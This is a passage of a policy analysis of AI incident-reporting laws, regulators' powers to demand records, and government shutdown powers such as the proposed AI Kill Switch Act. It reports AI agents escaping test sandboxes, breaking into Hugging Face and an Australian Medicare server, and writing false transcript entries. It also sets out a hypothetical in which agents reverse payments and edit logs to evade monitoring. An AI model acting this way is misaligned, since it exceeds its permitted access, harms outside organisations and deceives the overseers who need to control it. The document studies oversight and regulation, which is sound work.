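*California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. New York's RAISE Act, whose final text is *S. 8828*, copies most of SB 53's definitions but sets a shorter reporting deadline.

In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office. The European Commission's draft guidance, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), distinguishes this duty from the one in Article 73, which covers high-risk uses of AI. Article 55 requires only that developers report without undue delay, but the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the Code of Practice, sets deadlines in days. The Code is voluntary, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it.

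| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Since August 2025 for new models; enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| Trigger | A "critical safety incident", which usually requires death, injury or catastrophic harm | The same definition | A "serious incident"; the Code includes serious cybersecurity breaches |
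| Deadline | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours after the developer has grounds for a reasonable belief; the same 24-hour rule | Under the Code, 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; for 24-hour notices, the police or another suitable authority | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; the same rule for 24-hour notices | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
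| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Internal testing | Covered, except deception in a test meant to bring it out | The same | Probably covered for versions of a model on the market; doubtful for a model that never reaches it |

The deadlines start at different moments. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers a critical safety incident, which gives it some room to keep investigating before concluding that it has discovered one. New York leaves less room, because its 72 hours also start when the developer learns facts that would support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. The Code's deadlines start when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough.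 A developer that lacks some of the information must still file and record what is missing.

The American penalties are small relative to the revenue of the companies that face them. Both states fine only developers with annual revenue above $500 million, although smaller developers also have a duty to report. For a company just above that threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, and for the largest developers it is a tiny fraction of that. The European maximum is at least 3% of annual revenue for a company of any size. A company that expects a report to bring lawsuits and bad publicity might well prefer to risk the American fine.

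California's law gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to demand logs after it receives a report. The developer may amend its report but doesn't have to. New York's office can write rules that require more information after an incident. Each large developer there must also name three people to answer the office's inquiries, which would save time in an emergency. Under the Code, developers update the AI Office at least every four weeks, submit a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident and keep the documents for at least five years. The Code also calls for developers to keep records before any incident, because information about one can be lost or overwritten before the developer notices it.

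### The Hugging Face breach under these laws

OpenAI arguably had no duty under American state law to report the breach of Hugging Face. This was the conclusion that Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, reached for the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation. The definition of a critical safety incident is the same in California's law, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. It covers four kinds of event:

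- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to bring out that behaviour, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

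A catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The Hugging Face breach injured nobody and caused far less damage than that, so the first three categories do not apply. The fourth applies only if an incident meets all three of its conditions.

The agents may have met the first, deception. They got around their restrictions and used stolen information to try to pass their developer's test. But Arnold and Llerena point out that the agents might simply have used every means available to complete the task, and in July the public did not know whether they had tried to hide anything. The METR and Redwood investigation has since strengthened the case for deception, because some transcripts contained false entries about the agents' commands. OpenAI could still argue that those entries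 were aimed at an automatic scorer and did not subvert the company's monitoring.

The second condition concerns the purpose of the test. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and the wording supports their reading. The exclusion covers tests designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour itself, whereas ExploitGym was meant to measure hacking ability in a closed environment.

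Arnold and Llerena think the third condition, materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to meet. Nearly every improvement in a model's abilities raises the potential harm somewhat, and an incident with limited costs and no injuries falls far short of a mass-casualty event. A state could answer that the condition concerns risk, not harm already done. The law lists unsupervised cyberattacks and evasion of a developer's control among the routes to catastrophe, and the breach involved both. That argument seems defensible, but a company deciding whether to report could reasonably reject it.

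The deeper flaw is that the developer may need a full investigation to find out whether the law applies. Arnold and Llerena object that a report is supposed to produce that information. They would require developers to report model theft and loss of control even if no harm results, and also to report unexpected events, signs of dangerous abilities and security failures. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote California's law, told KQED that he still considers it strong but thinks the work is unfinished. An earlier bill of his was vetoed, and this one passed only after he softened it in response to industry opposition.

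European law reaches further. The Code gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and its definition of a model includes versions with few or no safety measures. That describes GPT-5.6 Sol as OpenAI used it in the test, although the case for including the unreleased research model is weaker. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law. It does not name cyberattacks, so a developer that had not signed the Code could argue that a break-in with none of these consequences falls outside the Act. The Commission also could not enforce the duty in July because its enforcement powers began on 2 August, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

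Data-protection law may also require a report. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox who reports and who answers* (2026) advises that under UK and EU rules a breach of personal data is reportable even if no human carried out the attack. The deadline for telling the regulator is normally 72 hours. But the duty falls on the organisation responsible for the data, in this case Hugging Face, which did not know whose agents had broken in.

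None of these deadlines would have made OpenAI disclose the incident sooner. It published its statement on 21 July, the day after it connected its agents to the breach. Counting from 20 July, New York's rule would have given it until 23 July, the Code until 25 July and California's law until 4 August. An earlier report on the warning signs of 26 May or 27 June would have helped, when OpenAI already knew that agents were behaving in ways it had not authorised. But those were near misses, and none of the three laws clearly requires a developer to report a near miss on its own.

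### The Medicare portal

The Medicare case shows how long an incident can stay hidden when no such deadline applies. The agent, an internal OpenAI model without the usual safeguards, had been given the task of researching medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency, then found a way to run commands on the Medicare statistics server without a password. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records, personal information or credentials, or that it kept any access.

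The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) dates the break-in to 18 June, which was early morning on 19 June in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the sequence of events from documents the government later tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, but the government heard nothing until 10 September, 83 days after the break-in by Australian time, when OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare.

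A reporting deadline would have shortened only part of that delay. OpenAI sent its email at least 29 days after it recorded the incident. Under a five-day rule like the Code's, the government would have known by 17 August. But up to 54 days passed before OpenAI recorded the incident, and a deadline that starts when the developer learns of an incident would not have shortened that period. Such a deadline can even reward a company for not looking for incidents. Arnold and Llerena warn of a similar problem when a law attaches reporting duties to risk assessments without requiring the assessments to be thorough.

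Searching for incidents is also expensive. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review of past training and testing after the Hugging Face affair. The review goes back to November 2025 and covers around 50 petabytes of data. In the week before an Australian parliamentary inquiry questioned the company in October, OpenAI said it was using about 7,000 specialised chips on the review and spending more than $500,000 a day. No government could search those records without the company, so a useful law would require developers to monitor their agents as well as report what they find.

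Kwon said OpenAI waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to those affected. He told the inquiry that the company now believes it is better to give notice with partial information. Many companies would make the same mistake, which is a good reason to set a short deadline in law. Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, which OpenAI said it would welcome.

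The government lost time as well. OpenAI had sent its email at 2.42 am to an address meant for security tips from the public, and nobody at Services Australia noticed it until a daily check the following afternoon. Staff rated the incident as low impact. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline at 6 pm that day, more than five and a half days after the email arrived. On 17 September, officials arranged a call with OpenAI's security team for five days later. The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the incident on 19 September.

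Much of this would have happened even under a legal duty to report. A 24-hour deadline for the company does little good if the recipient checks its inbox once a day and has no rule for deciding whom to call. OpenAI could have phoned, and Kwon conceded that it should have used the right channels. But a government that wants fast notice has to provide a staffed contact point and rehearse what happens after the first call.

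In the same documents, the head of information security at Services Australia wrote on 18 September that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement. Officials can have good reasons to stay silent briefly while they repair a system, but they may also want time to prepare for news coverage. A reporting law therefore needs a deadline for telling the public about an incident, one that applies even if neither the company nor the government is ready.

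By early October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving misaligned agents. On 18 September, an Australian ministerial adviser passed on press reports that the company would publish incidents within six business days if they were ready for disclosure, or twelve if they needed a minor investigation. The first period is shorter than California's 15 calendar days and the second is slightly longer, but OpenAI chose both and decides when an incident is ready.

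Anthropic has also disclosed incidents. In April, an early version of its model Mythos escaped from an isolated system after a researcher challenged it to, then went beyond the challenge by reaching the wider internet. The company told the Australian inquiry that it had found no incidents involving Australian government websites. When KQED investigated in July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers that had disclosed containment failures. Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers had reported none. Their systems may have been better contained, or the companies may have searched less thoroughly for failures or not disclosed those they found. Without a duty to report, outsiders cannot tell which.

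### Powers to demand records

Once an authority knows of an incident, it needs more detail than a short notice can give. Arnold and Llerena list many of the questions it needs answered: how hard it was to escape the test environment, what instructions and incentives the agents had, how long the breach went undetected, whether earlier incidents had occurred, and how the company plans to restart its tests safely. OpenAI's voluntary reports answered only some of these questions for Hugging Face.

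The EU has the clearest power to request evidence. *Article 91* of the AI Act lets the European Commission request documents and information from developers of general-purpose models, and *Article 92* lets it access the model itself. A request must state its legal basis, purpose and a deadline. A developer that refuses, or supplies false or incomplete information, risks the same fine of up to 3% of turnover.

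The Act sets no minimum time for a reply, so the Commission could demand one within days. The Commission sent its first requests, which concerned security, only in August 2026, so it is not yet known how fast the power works in an emergency. That will depend largely on whether the Commission has enough staff to read the replies. The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter recommended increasing the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff. They described the existing staff as exceptional but few, and always facing urgent deadlines.

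In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can order companies to answer written questions and produce documents, even without suspecting them of breaking the law. It used this power in January 2024 to study partnerships between AI developers and large technology companies. The companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had 45 days to respond, and FTC staff published their findings a year later. When the FTC suspects unfair or deceptive conduct, it can issue a civil investigative demand, but it must ask a court to enforce the demand if the company resists. These tools suit an inquiry into whether a company misled its customers, since the FTC's remit is consumer protection and competition. They are too slow to help contain an agent that is still active.

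Congress can ask questions faster. Senator Hawley gave OpenAI about three weeks to answer his letter on the Hugging Face breach, but such letters have no legal force. A committee can follow up with a subpoena, but enforcing one against an unwilling company usually requires a vote and then going to court. Legislators get most of their leverage from publicity. That was enough for the Australian inquiry to obtain an apology, an explanation of the delay and an admission that the government might never have found the breach. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined to appear and sent Kwon instead.

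The Defense Production Act of 1950 comes closest to an emergency power to demand information. It allows the US president to require reports, inspect records and take testimony to administer the Act, whose purpose is to secure the industrial capacity that national defence needs. In October 2023, President Biden used it in Executive Order 14110, which directed the Commerce Department to require developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to report their training plans, their safety test results and how they protected the model weights.

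Biden's order gave the department 90 days to impose the requirement. In September 2024, the department proposed making the reports quarterly, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the rule was final. A future president could issue a similar order, and a demand to a single company might take much less than 90 days. But a later president could revoke that order too, which makes it a poor basis for a permanent reporting system. Parts of the Act also lapse unless Congress renews them, and a company could challenge the claim that an inquiry into an AI accident serves national defence.

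### Notice within 24 hours

Apollo Research's *Capturing and Countering Threats to National Security* (2025) proposes a regime that combines the duty to report with the power to demand records. Apollo based the regime on existing American rules for nuclear power, aviation and hazardous biological research.

Before releasing a frontier system, the developer writes a "national security case", a structured argument that the system does not threaten national security. Any event that weakens a claim in that argument counts as an incident. The developer must notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it, and the agency coordinates containment across government if necessary. The agency may then investigate the cause and demand whatever information it needs, including some access to the model's inner workings. It can also recommend changes to the developer's safety and security procedures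 and make them binding.

Under Apollo's definition, a developer does not have to prove deception or estimate the risk of catastrophe, which solves a problem in the American state laws. Suppose OpenAI had claimed in a case for its research systems that agents under test could not reach the internet or communicate with each other. The observations of 26 May would have contradicted both claims, and a government agency would have heard about the observations by 27 May, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

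As Apollo describes it, however, the regime would probably have missed the incident, because it requires a case only for systems that a developer deploys, and OpenAI never intended to release the main model. To cover breaches like the one in July 2026, the government would have to require a case before a company gives a powerful model tools and lets it run internally. The developer also writes the claims, so if the case were vague, few events would count as incidents. An agency would need the power to reject a case whose claims were too weak.

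A low threshold could bring in more reports than the agency can handle. OpenAI's review alone found incidents affecting more than 100 organisations, and a rule that covered every unexpected action by an agent might produce thousands of notices, most of them trivial. The Medicare email shows how easily staff can overlook one important message. Apollo accepts that too broad a definition creates unnecessary work, but adds that a complicated one delays the decision to report. Arnold and Llerena suggest requiring only a simple notice at first, with details to follow, and letting companies group less urgent events into periodic reports. It also helps that there are few companies. The Code's safety chapter was drafted on the assumption that its duties would apply to about 5 to 15 developers, few enough for an agency to know each one's systems and agree in advance which incidents need a phone call.

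Another worry is that reports will leak. A description of how an agent escaped could help an attacker exploit the same flaw before anyone fixes it, and a government database of such descriptions would attract foreign spies. California and New York exempt incident reports from their public-records laws, and the EU Act has rules on confidentiality. An initial notice can also leave out the technical steps of an attack.

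Secrecy can also do harm, because other companies may run the same vulnerable software and need a warning. Arnold and Llerena criticise some state laws for restricting what officials can share from companies' assessments of their internal models, since federal agencies will usually have more of the expertise needed to use that information. The sensible arrangement is to share details of the flaw quickly with those who can fix it and publish an account of the incident later.

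Companies also fear that a report will be used as evidence against them. In the US, corporations cannot refuse to hand over documents on the ground of self-incrimination, though individual employees can refuse to testify against themselves. In the EU, companies have a limited right not to admit an infringement, but the Commission can still require them to provide facts and existing documents. The Code states that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but prosecutors and claimants can still use the report to work out where to look for evidence.

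The objection has some force, since a company that expects punishment for every honest report will disclose as little as the law allows. Air safety investigators face the same difficulty. US courts cannot admit the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the cause of a crash in a claim for damages, but the underlying facts remain available. A similar rule for AI could protect the notice while still giving investigators access to logs and witnesses. Arnold and Llerena note that the voluntary system creates a worse incentive, because companies that disclose face more scrutiny than those that stay silent. A duty that applied to every developer would remove much of that disadvantage.

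### Employees as a second source

A duty to report still depends on the company recognising an incident and admitting to it. If it doesn't, employees can tell the authorities. The OpenAI staff who saw the agents' message board in May or handled the alert in June could have told an outside authority weeks before Hugging Face noticed the attack.

SB 53 protects some whistleblowers. A developer may not retaliate against an employee who tells California's Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the danger or violation exists. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share the disclosures with directors every quarter. If an employee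 shows in court that a disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

The protection has gaps that would have mattered in June. It covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who stumbled on the message board might not qualify and would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected violations. But if even the breach was arguably not reportable, an employee who saw only the warning signs would struggle to identify a violation, or to show a danger on the scale of 50 deaths.

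New York offers whistleblowers even less protection. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* lists a ban on firing employees who flag risks among the original bill's four main requirements, but the final text has no such section. In the EU, the drafters of the Code's safety chapter found the existing protections limited and asked the AI Office to set up its own channel for anonymous reports. The office opened one in November 2025, and the EU's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

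Employees seem willing to talk. The newsletter attacksurfaceai cites media reports that OpenAI had been warned its training approach could lead to incidents like the one at Hugging Face. Such second-hand accounts are weak evidence of what managers knew, but they would give an investigator a good reason to demand the original messages.

An authority also has to be careful how it looks for these witnesses. Alabama's demand for the names of OpenAI employees who had raised safety concerns might help the state's investigators, but it would also give OpenAI's lawyers a reason to list those employees, and an employee with doubts about the next test might then not put them in writing.

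## Can a government order a developer to restrict or shut down a model?

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company's two most powerful models. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer within hours. The department ended the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026).

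This is the fullest test so far of a government's power to take a frontier model out of use. The government succeeded in one evening because Anthropic chose to obey and could switch off its own service. How officials would have responded to a refusal is unknown, and it remains doubtful whether the department had the authority to send such a letter.

### How a rule about foreigners became a global shutdown

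American export controls limit the goods and technology that companies may send abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers them, can privately notify a single company that it now needs a licence for certain transactions. Such an "is informed" letter takes effect immediately and without public consultation. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department had used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. The letter to Anthropic was far broader, because it covered every foreign national anywhere, including those living in the United States.

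That rule is awkward for a company that serves its models over the internet, because it can block connections from a particular country but can't tell a user's nationality from a connection. An American working in Paris could lawfully use Fable 5, while a French engineer on a work visa in San Francisco could not, even if she worked for Anthropic. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic said it could not block only foreign persons at such short notice, so it blocked everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised developers to consider whether they need a way to check their users' nationality. If Anthropic had already had one, it could have complied with the same letter without cutting off its American customers.

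The two sides disagree about what justified the order. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the government's version, as given by David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. In his account, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had shown that it could get around Fable's safeguards and obtain help that amounted to a working cyberweapon. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only when Anthropic refused.

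Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, and that the company had received only verbal evidence of a technique that essentially involved asking the model to read a particular set of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration in which the technique revealed a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. It reported that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any special technique.

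Outsiders cannot settle this dispute because the government has not published its evidence, but a government tester could help resolve it by giving Fable and GPT-5.5 the same tasks. If both models produced the same results, withdrawing only one of them did little for national security. The urgency was easier to defend if Fable could do much more than GPT-5.5.

The government lifted the order in stages. On 26 June, a second letter exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. This allowed American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure to use Mythos again. Fable still needed a licence until the whole order ended four days later.

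Even at its strictest, the letter would have been a poor way to contain an out-of-control system. It restricted who could use the models, but Anthropic's American staff could still run them. If the department had sent OpenAI the same letter in early July, when OpenAI's agents were escaping from their tests, the company would have had to keep its foreign employees away from the models, but American employees could have continued the tests.

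The US government also restricted a model that summer without issuing an order. AI Central's *Thinking Outside the Box* reports that for twelve days after the launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the White House limited the model to partners the government had vetted. OpenAI described this as a short-term step it took at the government's request. A request is quicker than a legal order and provokes no lawsuit, but it works only while the company wants to cooperate.

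### Is using a model an export?

The letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, relied on two legal grounds. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the bureau require a licence when goods or technology might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

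The second ground is a bad fit for a rule about all foreigners, because such a rule covers a Canadian hospital as well as a Russian spy agency. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter did not explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible. Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but they know of no precedent for imposing a worldwide licence requirement on that basis.

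The harder legal issue is what Anthropic would have exported. Rozenshtein distinguishes between the weights, the model's answers and access to the running model. Weights are the easiest to treat as controlled technology, because anyone who has them has the model. But customers never receive the weights, so a control on weights alone would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees. The company might have needed some of those employees to fix the flaw that worried the government.

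The government's best argument is probably that some of the model's answers could count as exports. Export rules define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and some of those items are tools for cyberattacks. If a model explained to a foreign user how to build such a tool, the explanation might be an export. This could justify blocking dangerous answers, but to justify blocking all foreign use, the department would also have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop those answers, which is what the two sides dispute.

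The department's case looks weakest on access to the model. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, the bureau did not treat remote use of software as an export, provided that no technology or source code was transferred. A 2016 rule added that theoretical or potential access to technology does not count as a release of it. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use, evidently because it thought the law had a gap.

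The department could reply that a hosted model differs from ordinary software because users can copy some of its abilities through distillation, which means sending it a huge number of questions and training their own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. The Harvard Law Review essay compares distillation to reverse engineering object code, the barely readable form into which a machine translates programmers' source code. An expert can laboriously work back from object code to source code, yet the rules do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export. It is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should matter more than the possibility of reverse engineering.

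Rozenshtein called the legal framework plausible at first sight, but he wrote that the day before the letter became public. Given the letter's text and the bureau's own earlier opinions, the argument that the department exceeded its powers seems stronger.

Other statutes would not clearly have worked better. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis for most American sanctions, covers more kinds of transaction than export law, and sanctions on Russia already extend to some cloud services. But the act forbids controls on "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. The department could also have put frontier models on its public list of controlled items. The Biden administration had added model weights to that list, but the Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025.

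A court might have settled some of this. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order set aside, arguing among other things that it exceeded the government's statutory authority. Judges can decide what "export" and "release" mean, and whether an order violates the constitutional protection of speech. They would have had much less room to review whether the danger justified the order, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, which courts normally use to review an agency's reasoning. The department withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, which would usually leave a court with little to decide.

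Anthropic wants officials to be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for such a power in an essay a few days before the letter arrived. A developer has an interest in asking for a careful process, since careful processes tend to be slow, but lawyers with no stake in the company want something similar. Just Security warned that unless the government considers broader safety rules, the department may be left with one-off private letters, from which other developers and the public learn nothing about the danger.

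### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would give the Secretary of Homeland Security a dedicated power to order a developer to restrict or stop a model. The secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect American networks and infrastructure. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach.

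To be covered, a system must have been developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at current US cloud prices. The company must also operate the system, offer it to others through an online service or similar means, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt. CISA would have to update the definitions by rule within 90 days and then every year, so it could later extend them to smaller or unreleased systems.

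The revenue test leaves a gap. A company that releases its first powerful model in March could earn billions from it by December and still not be covered by the law until January, because it earned nothing from that model the year before. CISA should close that gap in its first rule.

The bill would require companies to keep the ability to stop a model from answering, cut off its users, suspend a suspicious account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. CISA would also have to consider requiring gentler steps, such as slowing the model, giving it less computing power, disabling one capability, or moving customers to a backup or an earlier version. It would have to consider whether a measure might disrupt critical infrastructure. Customers would not be guaranteed a fallback, because CISA would only have to consider requiring one.

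The timetable is also a little strange. CISA must require companies to have a shutdown capability within 90 days, but has 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting a system down.

**What triggers an order.** The secretary must determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with it
- unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage
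- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by changing its own safety restrictions or obtaining its own weights without permission

Only the second kind requires any damage, so the secretary could act on a serious warning sign. This threshold is much lower than the 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in California's reporting law. But all four kinds exclude anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing".

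That exclusion might prevent the bill from covering the breach that inspired it. Anadolu Agency concluded that the July incident would not necessarily have activated the law, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) raises the same doubt. The government could reasonably argue that the exclusion did not apply, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and agents that have broken into another company's servers are no longer in one. OpenAI could reply that its test was still "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. Adding a sentence stating that the exclusion ends when a system leaves its test environment would settle that dispute. The breach might still fall outside the bill because OpenAI had never offered the main model involved to anyone.

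The secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, then order action proportionate to the incident. The company must carry out the order, because the bill gives officials no way to restrict or shut down the model themselves. As soon as practicable, the company must also preserve the weights and operating records, notify users where it can, and confirm that it has complied. CISA then checks compliance through audits, data from the system or a visit. The duty to preserve is one of the bill's most useful provisions, given the trouble over evidence in the Hugging Face case, but it starts only when the order arrives.

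**Appeals and fines.** A company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. If the secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. Both fines require notice and an opportunity for a hearing first. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for lifting it.

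### One incident under the bill

Imagine a developer that earns $2 billion a year from a model that cost $300 million to train. Several hospital groups use the model to manage appointments and supplies, and a payments company uses agents that run on it to settle disputed transactions. On the night of 1 March, the agents start reversing valid payments because this clears their queue faster, and they edit the company's logs to evade its monitoring. By morning they have caused $6 million of losses.

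The model and the developer are both covered. The losses are far below $100 million and nobody has died, but the incident must still be reported because the agents concealed their actions from a monitoring mechanism. The developer learns of the problem on 2 March and has until 17 March to report it. CISA has to rely on the payments company for earlier notice.

If it does, the secretary must determine that an incident has occurred, using logs that the agents have altered. The bill allows CISA to subpoena the developer's records, but the agents may keep reversing payments while it waits for them. The payments company's bank statements are probably the best evidence available that morning. The secretary must also reach two other senior officials, and the bill does not say what happens if one of them is unreachable.

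At noon on 2 March, the secretary orders the developer to suspend the payments company's account and disable financial transactions by agents for all other customers. The hospitals keep their service. If CISA could not tell whether agents elsewhere were doing the same thing, a complete suspension might be justified. The hospitals would then keep their service only if the developer had an earlier version ready.

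The developer has until noon on 4 March to ask for reconsideration and until 1 May to go to court. If it refuses to comply for three days, the maximum fine would be $60 million, more than the roughly $16 million it would earn from the model in that time. A company that earns $50 billion a year from a model would make about $410 million in three days, so the fine would be a much weaker deterrent. The Attorney General could ask a judge to compel the developer to comply, but that would take time.

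If the agents had done the same thing during an internal test that accidentally reached real accounts, the developer would have a good argument that the secretary had no power to issue the order.

### Rival bills and California's plan

The strongest competing proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), written by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would require only a preliminary determination and last up to 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last up to 90 days, and the secretary would need a new finding to renew it.

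This bill is more careful about the company's rights. Each order must state its basis and the conditions for lifting it, and the secretary has to justify it at an expedited hearing. Licensed independent auditors would also monitor the very largest developers. They would have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the secretary, which is a long time when the risk is imminent.

Both bills would have been hard to apply to the Hugging Face breach. The Kill Switch Act has a low threshold but excludes structured testing. The FRONTIER Act covers internal use, but the secretary would have to find a present or impending catastrophic risk, which the bill defines much as California's reporting law does. Officials who saw 700 agents attacking another company might have made that finding, since it concerns what could happen next, but the developer would have contested it. A bill with the Kill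 Switch Act's triggers and the FRONTIER Act's coverage would work better than either.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would create a federal department for AI and pause advanced AI development until the department was fully staffed and had written safety rules, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* adds that the department could order dangerous systems disconnected from the internet, modified or made inoperative.

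None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. The Kill Switch Act was in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu, the newly elected chair of the House Democratic caucus, wanted it passed before the Congress ended on 3 January. If it doesn't pass by then, he will have to reintroduce it. The FRONTIER Act was pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan was rewriting that bill and might go ahead without Obernolte.

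The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both houses, which makes a law granting some shutdown power more likely in 2027, though President Trump could still veto it. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for binding safety rules but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain.

California may move faster. On 18 November, Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations that would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. He also proposed independent testing throughout a model's training, development and use (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Newsom vetoed a similar shutdown provision in 2024 (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026).

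Under California's proposal, the developer would be responsible first for containing a dangerous model. The state would step in only if the danger were grave and the developer could not or would not act. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that the state would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of loss of control. An order would take effect immediately, though the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift it once the imminent danger has passed. The state's Office of Emergency Services would investigate after every order.

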